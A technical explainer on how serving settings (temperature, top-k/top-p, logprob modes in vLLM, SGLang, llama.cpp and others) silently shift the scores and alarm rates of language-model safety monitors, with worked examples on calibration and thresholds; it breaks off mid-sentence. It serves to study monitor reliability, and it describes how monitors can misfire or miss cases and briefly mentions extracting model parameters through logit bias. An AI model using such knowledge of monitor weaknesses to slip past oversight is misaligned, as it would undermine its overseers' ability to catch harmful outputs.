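# How inference settings change the meaning of a safety monitor's confidence score

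## What does a monitor learn from token probabilities?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model and raises an alarm when a request looks harmful, or when an answer looks harmful or wrong. For each case, many monitors compute a single number from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and raise the alarm when that number crosses a fixed threshold. The number depends on the model, the text, and the inference configuration, which covers every setting that affects generation without retraining, from the randomness of word choice to the version of the serving software.

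Suppose an operator handles 100,000 harmless requests a day. The operator scores a sample of them, sets the alarm threshold at the score that only 1% exceed, and hires enough reviewers to read about 1,000 false alarms a day. Some weeks later, another team changes a sampling default in a server update without telling the monitor's owner. The model's weights and the users have not changed, but the reviewers could now get 3,000 alarms a day, or 50, because the share of harmless requests that exceed the threshold is no longer 1%.

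These figures are imaginary, but settings do change in this way. ywang96 (2025), a maintainer of the open-source serving software vLLM, traced one user's problem to an earlier update that made the server take its default sampling settings from each model's configuration file. Qwen2.5-VL's file in effect restricted the choice to the single most probable token, so raising the temperature (the usual control for randomness) did nothing. The maintainer closed the report as a change of default behaviour, not a bug. Modular's library similarly uses the user's own values first, then the model's configuration file, then the library's defaults, so a setting that the user leaves unspecified can differ from one model to the next.

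### Logits, probabilities and scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

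| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| no | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| maybe | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. Engineers prefer log-probabilities because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. In the table, each log-probability is the logit minus 2.41. Softmax always subtracts a single amount from all the logits, so only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

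The usual confidence scores follow directly. The chosen-token log-probability is the entry for the token that the model actually produced: −1.41 if it wrote "no". For an answer $y_1,\dots,y_L$ to a prompt $x$, the sequence log-probability is the sum

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Long answers get low sums simply because they are long, so many monitors divide by $L$; *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives both versions, with the sign reversed so that higher means more uncertain. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step. It is 0.83 in the example, where the possible range runs from 0 (one certain token) to 1.10 (three equally likely ones). The top-two margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens, here 0.42. Entropy and margin at a given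 step do not depend on which token the model goes on to produce, whereas the chosen-token log-probability does.

Scoring a whole answer requires combining the values from its tokens, and the method chosen can greatly affect how well the score detects wrong answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested many methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly picked right one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). For GPT-OSS 20B on the MATH benchmark, the summed negative log-probability reached 0.91, while the average of the same log-probabilities reached 0.41, worse than chance. The paper used the 20 most probable tokens at each step, the most that commercial interfaces expose, so its entropy values leave out the less probable tokens. Using the full vocabulary made little difference. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning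 Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared averages, minimums and slopes over different stretches of a text. It found the first few tokens the most informative overall, though summaries of the full response did better in one of its settings.

### Uncertainty, error and harm

All the scores so far are generation scores, because they come from the token probabilities of the model that the monitor watches. A verdict score comes from a separate safety classifier, usually a second language model. The classifier takes the conversation as input and answers with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability it gives to the unsafe label. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, apply softmax to just two logits, those of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at the start of the classifier's output. Only the gap between the two matters, so the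 result can be written as

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}},$$

where $z$ stands for a label's logit.

Their system raises an alarm when this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, for which they suggest presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

There is more than one way to compute a verdict score. *TWGuard* (2026) starts from the log-probability of the first token, which comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-label formula but also keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities and the label mass (the total probability on the two labels). Suppose a classifier gives "unsafe" 0.06, "safe" 0.02 and everything else 0.92. The two-label score is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 and the full-vocabulary score is 0.06, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm only with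 the two-label score. The gap should be small for a classifier that nearly always answers with one of the labels.

Wang and Li also argue that some classifiers offer no usable number. Their example is Qwen3Guard, whose first token carries no judgment because the model writes its verdict inside a line of structured text. But *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports ranking and calibration results for Qwen3Guard, so Wang and Li's objection seems to be about where in the output to look for the number.

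A verdict score is designed to be evidence of harm, but it is less clear what a generation score is evidence of. High entropy shows that the model spread its probability over several continuations, which may be because it does not know the answer or only because there are many ways to begin the sentence. The evidence is mixed on whether this kind of uncertainty goes along with error. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three fairly small open models. On short factual questions, most scores separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well or better. On a task about staying faithful to a supplied document, most were close to chance. For Llama-2-13B on that task, the best signal was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. The longest fifth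 of its answers contained unsupported claims 85% of the time, compared with 27% for the shortest fifth. A summed log-probability also grows with length, so some of its apparent predictive performance may be due to length, although Agnimo and colleagues found that length does not explain the performance of every score.

Harm can be predictable from generation probabilities, but it takes a trained model to make the connection. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a monitor that takes the watched model's 50 most probable tokens at each of its first few steps and predicts the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe. The idea is that refusal and compliance may both still be likely early in an answer, and a monitor that sees only the sampled token misses this. For the training targets, they sampled 16 continuations from each partial answer, had a judge model label them,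 and used the fraction labeled unsafe.

A monitor can use uncertainty alongside harm. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small prompt classifier that refuses a request when the unsafe probability reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request to review if no class has a probability above 0.55. A change in the unsafe probability produces wrong refusals, while a change in the highest class probability only lengthens the review queue.

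### From logits to the drawn token

Between the logits and the finished text comes the sampler, the part of the serving software that picks each token. A typical sampler does the following:

1. It receives the logits. Their softmax is the raw distribution.
2. It applies logit edits. A mask rules tokens out, a bias adds a constant to the logits of selected tokens, and a penalty lowers tokens that have already appeared.
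3. It divides the logits by the temperature, which flattens the distribution above 1 and sharpens it below 1.
4. It truncates: top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The survivors' probabilities then go up in proportion until they sum to one.
5. The result is the processed distribution. The sampler draws a token from it at random and appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits.

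A monitor can read token probabilities after step 1 or after step 4. Steering and reasoning mode affect even the raw distribution. Steering changes the model's internal activations before it computes any logits, and reasoning mode adds text to the context for every later token.

Programs apply these steps in different orders. According to its documentation, vLLM records raw log-probabilities first, then applies masks and biases, then penalties, and then samples. Ewerlof's *Sampling args in llama-server* says that llama.cpp applies penalties first, then its truncation rules, and temperature last. *Sampling parameters*, a documentation page from another project, puts temperature first and penalties last.

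In the three-token example, with a temperature of 2 and top-p of 0.9, the order of the two steps changes which tokens can appear. If truncation comes first, "yes" and "no" together reach 0.91 and "maybe" drops out. If temperature comes first, the probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so "yes" and "no" reach only 0.81 and "maybe" stays in. Two programs with identical settings can therefore differ, with one producing "maybe" about a fifth of the time and the other never producing it. Copying a threshold from one to the other requires matching the order of the steps as well as the settings.

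### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

A monitor can be good or bad in several respects, and a change of settings need not affect them all.

A monitor ranks well when it scores bad cases higher than good ones. AUROC measures this without a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one bad and one good case in which the bad case scores higher, counting ties as half.

Calibration is about whether a score can pass for a probability. If a classifier gives 0.8 to a thousand conversations, about 800 of them should be unsafe. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

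$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is best for both measures. The number of bins is a convention (Huang and colleagues use ten, and *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* uses fifteen), so ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

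A monitor's operating point is its false-positive rate and recall at the threshold it uses. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that trigger an alarm, and recall is the share of bad cases that do.

In an invented example, a monitor scores six answers by their average negative log-probability and raises an alarm at 1.0 or above. A new configuration adds 0.3 to every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged but shifts the operating point, because answers that originally scored at least 0.7 now trigger the alarm.

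| Case | Old score | Alarm | New score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | no | 0.7 | no |
| good | 0.6 | no | 0.9 | no |
| good | 0.9 | no | 1.2 | yes |
| bad | 0.8 | no | 1.1 | yes |
| bad | 1.2 | yes | 1.5 | yes |
| bad | 1.6 | yes | 1.9 | yes |

The bad case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs both before and after the change, so AUROC stays at 0.89. The false-positive rate rises from zero to one-third, and recall rises from two-thirds to 100%. If the configuration had subtracted 0.3 instead, recall would have fallen to one-third. An evaluation that reports only AUROC would show no change in either case.

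Verdict scores behave the same way on a different scale. In Wang and Li's formula, the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equals $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. Anything that adds 1 to the classifier's "unsafe" logit therefore turns every 0.50 into 0.73 and every 0.10 into 0.23. The cases keep their order, but the operating point shifts, and scores that were calibrated to observed frequencies now overstate the danger. Real settings will rarely shift the log-odds of every case by the same amount, and uneven shifts can also change the ranking.

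Measured systems also show that better ranking does not always bring better calibration, even with no change of configuration. Among the classifiers that Lek and colleagues compared, Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe text best on average, but Qwen3Guard was less well calibrated than their own LLaDA-Guard (ECE of 0.138 against 0.088). The contrast was sharper for ShieldGemma 2B on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a threshold-free measure of ranking, was 0.91, but its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a milder case for generation scores. In one comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, sequence probability ranked answers slightly better than mean token entropy (AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58) but had a larger calibration error (0.29 against 0.25).

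Operators mostly care about low false-positive rates, because harmless requests dominate real traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for this reason. In the opening example, suppose 100 harmful requests arrive each day alongside the 100,000 harmless ones, and the monitor catches 80 of the harmful ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers find those 80 real cases among 1,080 alarms. If the rate rises to 3%, they have to find the same 80 cases among 3,080 alarms.

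Summary measures can hide how a monitor performs at low false-positive rates, as *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also points out. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that used a model's internal activations as well as observable behaviour. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of bad cases at a threshold chosen to keep false positives within 5%.

False-positive rates can also be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 text-similarity guardrails whose published code had estimated these rates by interpolating between thresholds. For one guardrail, the code gave a rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but counting the alarms gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. The only safe way to know an alarm rate is to apply the deployed rule to real cases and count the alarms.

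### Two routes from a setting to an alarm

An inference setting can change both the text the model writes and the number the monitor computes for a given text. An experiment can isolate the second effect by holding the text fixed. Teacher forcing does this by running an existing answer through the model and recording the probability of each token in it, without generating new ones. Agnimo and colleagues needed teacher forcing because human annotators had already labelled a set of answers, but the dataset contained no logits, and new answers would not have matched the labels.

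Each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different token can alter everything after it. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent that either looks up an order or escalates the case to a human, depending on a few tokens. Turning off random sampling does not fully prevent such divergence, because servers process requests in batches and the composition of a batch can slightly shift the logits, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied.

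Many settings have both effects. In the Qwen2.5-VL incident, the new default left only one token to choose from at each step. In the processed distribution, every chosen token would have had a probability of 1, so every log-probability and entropy would have been zero whatever the text, and the AUROC of a monitor that used them would have fallen to 0.5. A monitor that used the raw distribution would have given any particular text the same score as before. But the model would have chosen the most probable token every time, so the log-probabilities of its chosen tokens would have tended to be higher than when the operator set the threshold, and the monitor would have raised fewer alarms.

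Verdict scores depend less on the watched model's settings. The classifier works on finished text, so those settings can affect its score only by changing the text. However, the classifier's own settings can change the score directly, as a bias on its label tokens does.

Some changes act mainly through the text. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool on March 4, 2026 and reversed the change on April 7. It had announced the change in the product, and the underlying model interface was unaffected. Even so, with two other changes overlapping, Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Faults can have similar effects. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug in the top-k step affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

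If alarms jump when only the number has moved, the answers are no worse than before and the extra alarms are noise. If the text has changed, the alarms may be correct, because the model may be producing more harmful or mistaken answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, sampled their 16 continuations at a temperature of 1.0, so their monitor predicts the risk at that temperature. At another temperature the true share of unsafe continuations may be different, and a well-calibrated prediction can become wrong even though the monitor and the partial answer are the same.

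## Which distribution do the returned log-probabilities describe?

A monitor usually gets its token probabilities from a field in the serving software's response, such as `logprobs`. Some engines compute these values from the raw distribution and others from the processed one, and some have switched from one to the other between versions. Modular warns that fields with the same name can behave differently across models and frameworks.

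### vLLM's four modes

vLLM is the best-documented case. Its developers rewrote the engine, and vLLM's guide to the new version, V1, lists the meaning of log-probabilities among the differences from the old one, V0. By default, V1 returns log-probabilities as soon as it has computed them from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature or penalties. The numbers need not match the probabilities with which the sampler drew the tokens.

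The server flag `--logprobs-mode` has four options, which return either log-probabilities or logits in "raw" or "processed" form. Raw values come from before any change to the logits, such as a ban on certain words, and processed values come from after all changes, including temperature, top-k and top-p.

The three-token example from the previous section shows the difference. The logits are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "maybe". Suppose a request sets the temperature to 0.5 with no truncation. The sampler divides the logits by 0.5, giving 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The table shows what a monitor would log for the drawn token.

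| Mode | If the model draws "no" | If it draws "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| `raw_logprobs` (default) | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| `processed_logprobs` | −2.14 | −0.14 |
| `raw_logits` | 1 | 2 |
| `processed_logits` | 2 | 4 |

A monitor that flags any token with a log-probability below −2 would flag "no" in the processed mode but not in the raw mode, even though the model, text and temperature are the same. Adding a constant to the threshold would not fix this, because switching to processed values lowers the log-probability of "no" by about 0.7 and raises that of "yes" by about 0.3.

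The two logit modes are easier to misread because they return numbers that can be positive and that mean little on their own. Some client programs check which mode the server is using. For example, pita, a library that computes its own token metrics, has a compatibility check in its *vLLM Backend* that raises an error unless the server is in `raw_logits` mode.

When temperature is the only change, a monitor can convert raw log-probabilities into processed ones. If $p_i$ is the raw probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ its probability at temperature $T$, then

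$$\log q_i = \frac{\log p_i}{T} - \log \sum_j p_j^{1/T}.$$

For "no", the first term is −2.82 and the second adds 0.67, which gives −2.14 after rounding. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but most interfaces return only the top few tokens. The reverse conversion fails once the sampler has truncated the distribution, because every discarded token has a processed probability of zero, whatever its original probability was.

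### Why training teams wanted processed values

According to the guide for vLLM 0.8.4, V1 was already the default engine but returned only raw log-probabilities, and support for adjusted ones was still in progress. Operators who needed the old values had to set an environment variable that switched V1 off.

The demand for processed values came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has generated. An inference engine generates the answers, and a separate trainer updates the weights. Many training methods weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by the probability with which the engine drew it. The denominator has to come from the processed distribution because the engine sampled from that distribution.

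Suppose the weights have not changed and the trainer applies the temperature of 0.5 to its own logits, which gives 0.117 for "no". If the engine also reports 0.117, the ratio is 1, as it should be. If the engine reports the raw 0.245, the ratio is 0.48, and the trainer treats the unchanged model as if it had become about half as likely to write "no".

22quinn (2025), in *[Sampler] Support returning final logprobs*, merged on August 21, 2025, met this need by making the two processed modes return the final values, after temperature and truncation. The modes kept their existing names, so `processed_logprobs` had a different meaning before this change. For other training software, LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch* describes a plan to adopt the final values once a vLLM release included them, and notes that earlier versions could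 not return them.

LeonEricsson also found that vLLM sometimes returned "not a number" as the log-probability of the chosen token. In most programming languages, any less-than comparison with that value is false, so a monitor that raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold would let the case through without reporting an error.

The new definition took effect in version 0.10.2. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, one team reported lower rewards after upgrading. They suspected changes to the sampler but doubted that the new definition was to blame. When they went back to recording the log-probabilities straight after temperature scaling, the rewards stayed just as low. The cause was a bug in their own code for loading checkpoints.

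*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) provides better evidence of an effect. It describes moving the training system PipelineRL from vLLM 0.8.5, which ran the V0 engine, to 0.18.1, which ran V1. In the first run on V1, the reward and the trainer's log-probabilities soon diverged from those of the V0 run. V1 was returning raw log-probabilities, but PipelineRL needed processed ones. Switching to `processed_logprobs` removed the average offset, and the mean ratio then stayed very close to 1.

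The training curves still did not match until the team also changed the caching and scheduling defaults, reproduced the way V0 loaded new weights, and computed the model's last layer at higher precision. The meaning of the field therefore explains the average shift but only part of the discrepancy. PipelineRL's developers could see the offset because their trainer computed the same probabilities independently, whereas a monitor that reads only the engine's output has no second set to compare.

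### What other engines return

SGLang, another open-source engine, has the opposite default. SGLang's *environment variables*, which covers version 1.0 and later, lists `SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB`, a setting that returns the values from before temperature "instead of the post-sampling values" and is off by default. The entry does not explain whether "post-sampling" includes truncation as well as temperature. SGLang's *sampling params* describes the request option for log-probabilities but does not mention the distribution there.

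SGLang also takes its default temperature and truncation settings from each model's configuration file, as vLLM did in the Qwen2.5-VL incident. With both defaults in place, an operator who never sets a temperature can still get differently scaled scores after switching to another model's configuration file.

Like vLLM, the llama.cpp server has switched from returning processed values to returning raw ones. Its earlier documentation, revised in *server: fix incorrectly reported token probabilities*, described the returned probabilities as those "given the sampling settings". With a negative temperature, which makes the server always choose the most probable token, it instead reported a plain softmax of the logits. In December 2024, *server : fix logprobs, make it OAI-compatible* made values from before sampling the default, as part of matching OpenAI's response format.

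The `post_sampling_probs` option returns the processed values under different field names, with `prob` in place of `logprob` and `top_probs` in place of `top_logprobs`. A monitor that reads `logprob` will therefore fail visibly instead of reading a different quantity under the old name. vLLM lacks this safeguard because its field names stay the same in every mode.

The code in that llama.cpp change also contains two special values that could distort a score. If a token's probability rounds to zero, the server reports its log-probability as the lowest number it can store, about −3.4 × 10³⁸, because the response format cannot represent minus infinity. A single such value would dominate any average. The second value appears in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The code gave accepted tokens a placeholder probability of 1, with a note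 to set it later, so a monitor could have logged them as completely certain.

The documentation for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM is less clear. An older, undated version of NVIDIA's *API Reference* describes the option `return_log_probs` only as controlling whether the result contains log probabilities. A third-party copy of newer documentation, *sampling params*, lists a mode setting that defaults to raw log probabilities. The alternative is processed log probabilities, taken after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied.

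The evidence for OpenAI's API comes from a research paper, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025). Its method detects false answers from the average entropy of the returned top tokens. According to the paper, systems such as vLLM and the OpenAI API typically compute log-probabilities from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever temperature the sampler uses.

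| Software | Version or date | Default values | How to get the others | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 | 0.18.1 (2026) | raw | `processed_logprobs` | before 0.10.2, processed values were not final |
| SGLang | 1.0 or later | processed | `SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB` | effect of truncation not stated |
| llama.cpp server | December 2024 | raw | `post_sampling_probs` | field names change with the option |
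| TensorRT-LLM | undated | raw | processed mode | third-party copy; older official reference does not name the distribution |
| OpenAI API | 2025 | raw | not described | account by Moslonka and colleagues |

The paper's statement is correct for vLLM V1 at its default setting and for llama.cpp since December 2024. It is wrong for SGLang's default, and would have been wrong for the V0 engine whose values PipelineRL had to reproduce. Moslonka and colleagues conclude that their entropy score stays stable when users sample at a low temperature. Whether it does depends on the engine, and even with raw values the score is stable only for a given text, because temperature also changes which text the model writes. Their experiments could not have revealed a problem with temperature scaling because they sampled at a temperature of 1, where scaling changes nothing.

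If the documentation is unclear, an operator can use two requests to test whether the returned log-probabilities include temperature. Both requests use the same prompt, turn truncation off, and ask for a single token and its top two log-probabilities. One sets the temperature to 1 and the other to 0.5. The model computes the first position before any token is drawn, so raw values will be the same in both responses, apart from slight numerical noise. If the values include temperature, the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities will be twice as large at 0.5 as at 1. In the three-token example, it would go from 1 to 2.

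### Logit bias in commercial interfaces

An engine can also include some adjustments in the returned values and leave out others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes commercial interfaces that used to add the user's logit bias to the logits, apply softmax, and return the top log-probabilities of the result. OpenAI's interface accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, a bias of 1 on "no" would have raised its returned log-probability from −1.41 to −0.76.

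This combination of features leaked information about the models' parameters. After Carlini and colleagues reported the leak, OpenAI and Google modified their interfaces to make extraction harder or more expensive. A team that used a logit bias at the time could not safely keep the same threshold after that change. An operator can check whether a bias affects the returned values today by repeating the two-request test with the same temperature in both requests and a bias on one token in the second.

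According to the vLLM guide, the default mode returns log-probabilities calculated without any logit edits. A token that the server has banned can therefore still appear in the returned list with a high probability, even though the server cannot sample it.

### How much of the distribution is visible

Even when the operator knows which distribution the values describe, the interface may leave out most of it. OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 log-probabilities per token when Moslonka and colleagues wrote. vLLM has the same limit by default, according to an answer on its forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, but the operator can raise it as far as the whole vocabulary. Generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of values returned. SGLang's only cap is the size of the vocabulary.

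The limit affects entropy scores because entropy is a sum over all tokens. If the top $K$ tokens leave out a total probability of $Q$, the missing entropy is greatest when the remaining $M$ tokens share $Q$ equally. It is then

$$\Delta H_{\max} = Q \log_2 \frac{M}{Q}$$

bits. Moslonka and colleagues sampled with top-k set to 50, so with 10 visible tokens they would take $M$ to be 40. For a missing probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.12 bits.

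However, top-k truncates only the processed distribution, and they themselves report that vLLM returns values from the raw one, where the rest of the vocabulary still has some probability. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one of the models they tested, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so $M$ is about 131,000 and the bound rises to 0.24 bits. The practical error is usually much smaller. Across 180,000 tokens from that model, the median missing probability was below 0.0001 by the tenth token. The error is a concern at steps where the model spreads its probability widely, which are also the steps an uncertainty monitor is meant to catch.

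A verdict score needs the probabilities of particular labels. If "unsafe" is not among the returned tokens, its exact probability is unknown, but it is no higher than that of the last token listed. Treating a missing label as having zero probability is harmless for an alarm threshold of 0.5 on the full-vocabulary score. It can be wrong for the two-label score, which depends on the ratio between "safe" and "unsafe" even when both are improbable. SGLang avoids the problem with an option that returns log-probabilities for any token the user specifies.

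Truncation can shorten the list further when the values are processed. In llama.cpp, `top_probs` may hold fewer entries than the user requested. If top-p leaves only three tokens, an entropy score designed for 20 values must be computed from three. A monitor that treats a short list as a failed request could discard the steps at which the model was most certain.

Teacher forcing requires log-probabilities for text that the monitor supplies, and vLLM treats that text as part of the prompt. Version 0.8.4 could return prompt log-probabilities only with prefix caching turned off. Prefix caching saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text. The current version accepts these requests with caching on, but it ignores the cache and recomputes the full prompt, so rescoring a long conversation after every turn means reprocessing the whole conversation each time.

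## What do temperature and truncation do to a confidence score?

Temperature acts on probabilities as a power. At any one step, a token's logit is its raw log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ therefore gives the same result as dividing the log-probabilities by $T$:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp\left(\log p(v)/T\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(\log p(u)/T\right)} = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}},$$

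where $p$ is the raw distribution and $p_T$ the distribution after temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the sampler in effect squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 2 it takes square roots.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of tokens within a single distribution (*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, 2024). But a monitor compares different cases, and changing the temperature can change their order unless there are only two possible tokens.

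### Two labels: the threshold moves

A classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" is the simple case. If $p$ is the raw probability of "unsafe" and $1-p$ that of "safe", the denominators cancel when one divides the two tempered probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Temperature divides the log-odds by $T$. Suppose an operator chose an alarm threshold of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, the server returns processed probabilities, and someone lowers the classifier's temperature to 0.5. A processed score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The new temperature squares the odds, so raw odds of 3 to 1 are now enough, which is a raw score of 0.75. In general, a threshold $\tau$ on the processed score acts like a raw threshold of

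$$\tau_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\tau^{T}}{\tau^{T} + (1-\tau)^{T}}.$$

| Threshold on the processed score | Raw score needed at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The first three rows are the presets that OpenGuardrails suggests. Lowering the temperature moves each equivalent raw threshold towards 0.5, so a frozen threshold of 0.7 produces more alarms and a frozen threshold of 0.3 produces fewer. The cases keep their order, so AUROC stays the same. The extra alarms at 0.9 are the cases with raw scores between 0.75 and 0.9, and the operator can only find out how many there are by counting. Calibration also changes. If the raw scores matched observed frequencies, the cases that now show 0.9 are unsafe only 75% of the time.

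*Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a small model that judges whether computer logs look anomalous. Temperature can change the model's decisions at thresholds other than 0.5, but not its decisions at 0.5 or its AUROC. On logs from a system excluded from its training, the model missed 2,105 anomalies and raised 84 false alarms with at least 0.9 confidence. A single temperature fitted on other data brought nearly all of these false alarms below 0.9 confidence, but left most of the misses at or above it. This could be because the misses had more extreme log-odds. Halving the log-odds lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81, but a score of 0.999 only to 0.97.

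The conversion works for the two-label score even when the classifier gives some probability to other tokens, because that score depends only on the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. It doesn't work for the full-vocabulary score, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. The classifier in the first section gave "unsafe" 0.06, "safe" 0.02 and everything else 0.92. At a temperature of 0.5, its two-label score rises from 0.75 to 0.90 however the 0.92 is spread. Its full-vocabulary score falls from 0.06 to 0.004 if one other token holds the whole 0.92, but rises to 0.27 if 92 tokens hold 0.01 each.

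### Many tokens: the order can change

The same difficulty applies to generation scores, because the model usually chooses among thousands of tokens at each step. Suppose the confidence score at each of two steps is the probability of the most probable token.

- In case A, two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each.
- In case B, one token has 0.45 and 55 others have 0.01 each.

At a temperature of 1, A looks slightly more confident than B, with a score of 0.5 compared to 0.45. At a temperature of 0.5, A's two squares are still equal, so its score stays at 0.5. In B, the square of 0.45 is 0.2025, while the other 55 squares add up to only 0.0055, so B's score rises to 0.2025/0.208, or about 0.97, and B now looks more confident than A. The ranking by entropy also reverses, because lowering the temperature leaves A's entropy at 0.69 but reduces B's from 2.89 to 0.23.

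A formula in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the cause visible. Let $r_j$ be the probability of each rival token divided by that of the top token. The top token's probability at temperature $T$ is then

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j r_j^{1/T}}.$$

Case A has one rival with a ratio of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power. Case B has 55 rivals, each with a ratio of 0.022, and squaring shrinks ratios that small almost to zero. So a low temperature raises the score a lot when many weak rivals share the remaining probability, but only a little when a few strong rivals share it. Lowering the temperature to about 0.95 is enough to tie A and B.

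Raising the temperature can also reverse the order of two cases' confidence scores. In a three-token example from the same work, one case scores 0.576 and another 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but at 3 the first scores 0.411 and the second 0.428. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a three-image example in which the second image overtakes the first at a temperature of 0.3 and the third overtakes the second at 3.

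These examples prove that reversals are possible, but the sources disagree about how much they matter. Two cases swap places if they tie once at some temperature between the old one and the new one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* argues that temperature re-ranks only a vanishingly small set of inputs, those whose sums of rival terms are equal at the new temperature. That condition requires an exact tie at the new temperature, which is much stricter than what a swap requires.

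The measurements suggest that ordinary temperatures have little effect on how confidence scores rank answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared image classifiers on a 100-class task before and after fitting a temperature. Calibration error fell for every model, but the classifiers became hardly any better at setting aside the images they would get wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, divided the logits of ten small ten-class image classifiers by different temperatures and used the top-two margin to separate correct answers from mistakes. AUROC was 0.841 at a temperature of 1, 0.830 at 2 and 0.784 at 30. The logits and answers were the same each time, so the whole decline comes from re-ranking. Most of it occurs at temperatures that no one would use to generate text.

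A language model has far more possible tokens than these classifiers have classes, so steps like case B can arise in more ways. Results from image models may therefore understate the re-ranking in text. The next section covers direct tests on text.

For a whole answer, temperature adds a further term at every step. Writing $p_t$ for the raw distribution at step $t$, the log-probability of the answer becomes

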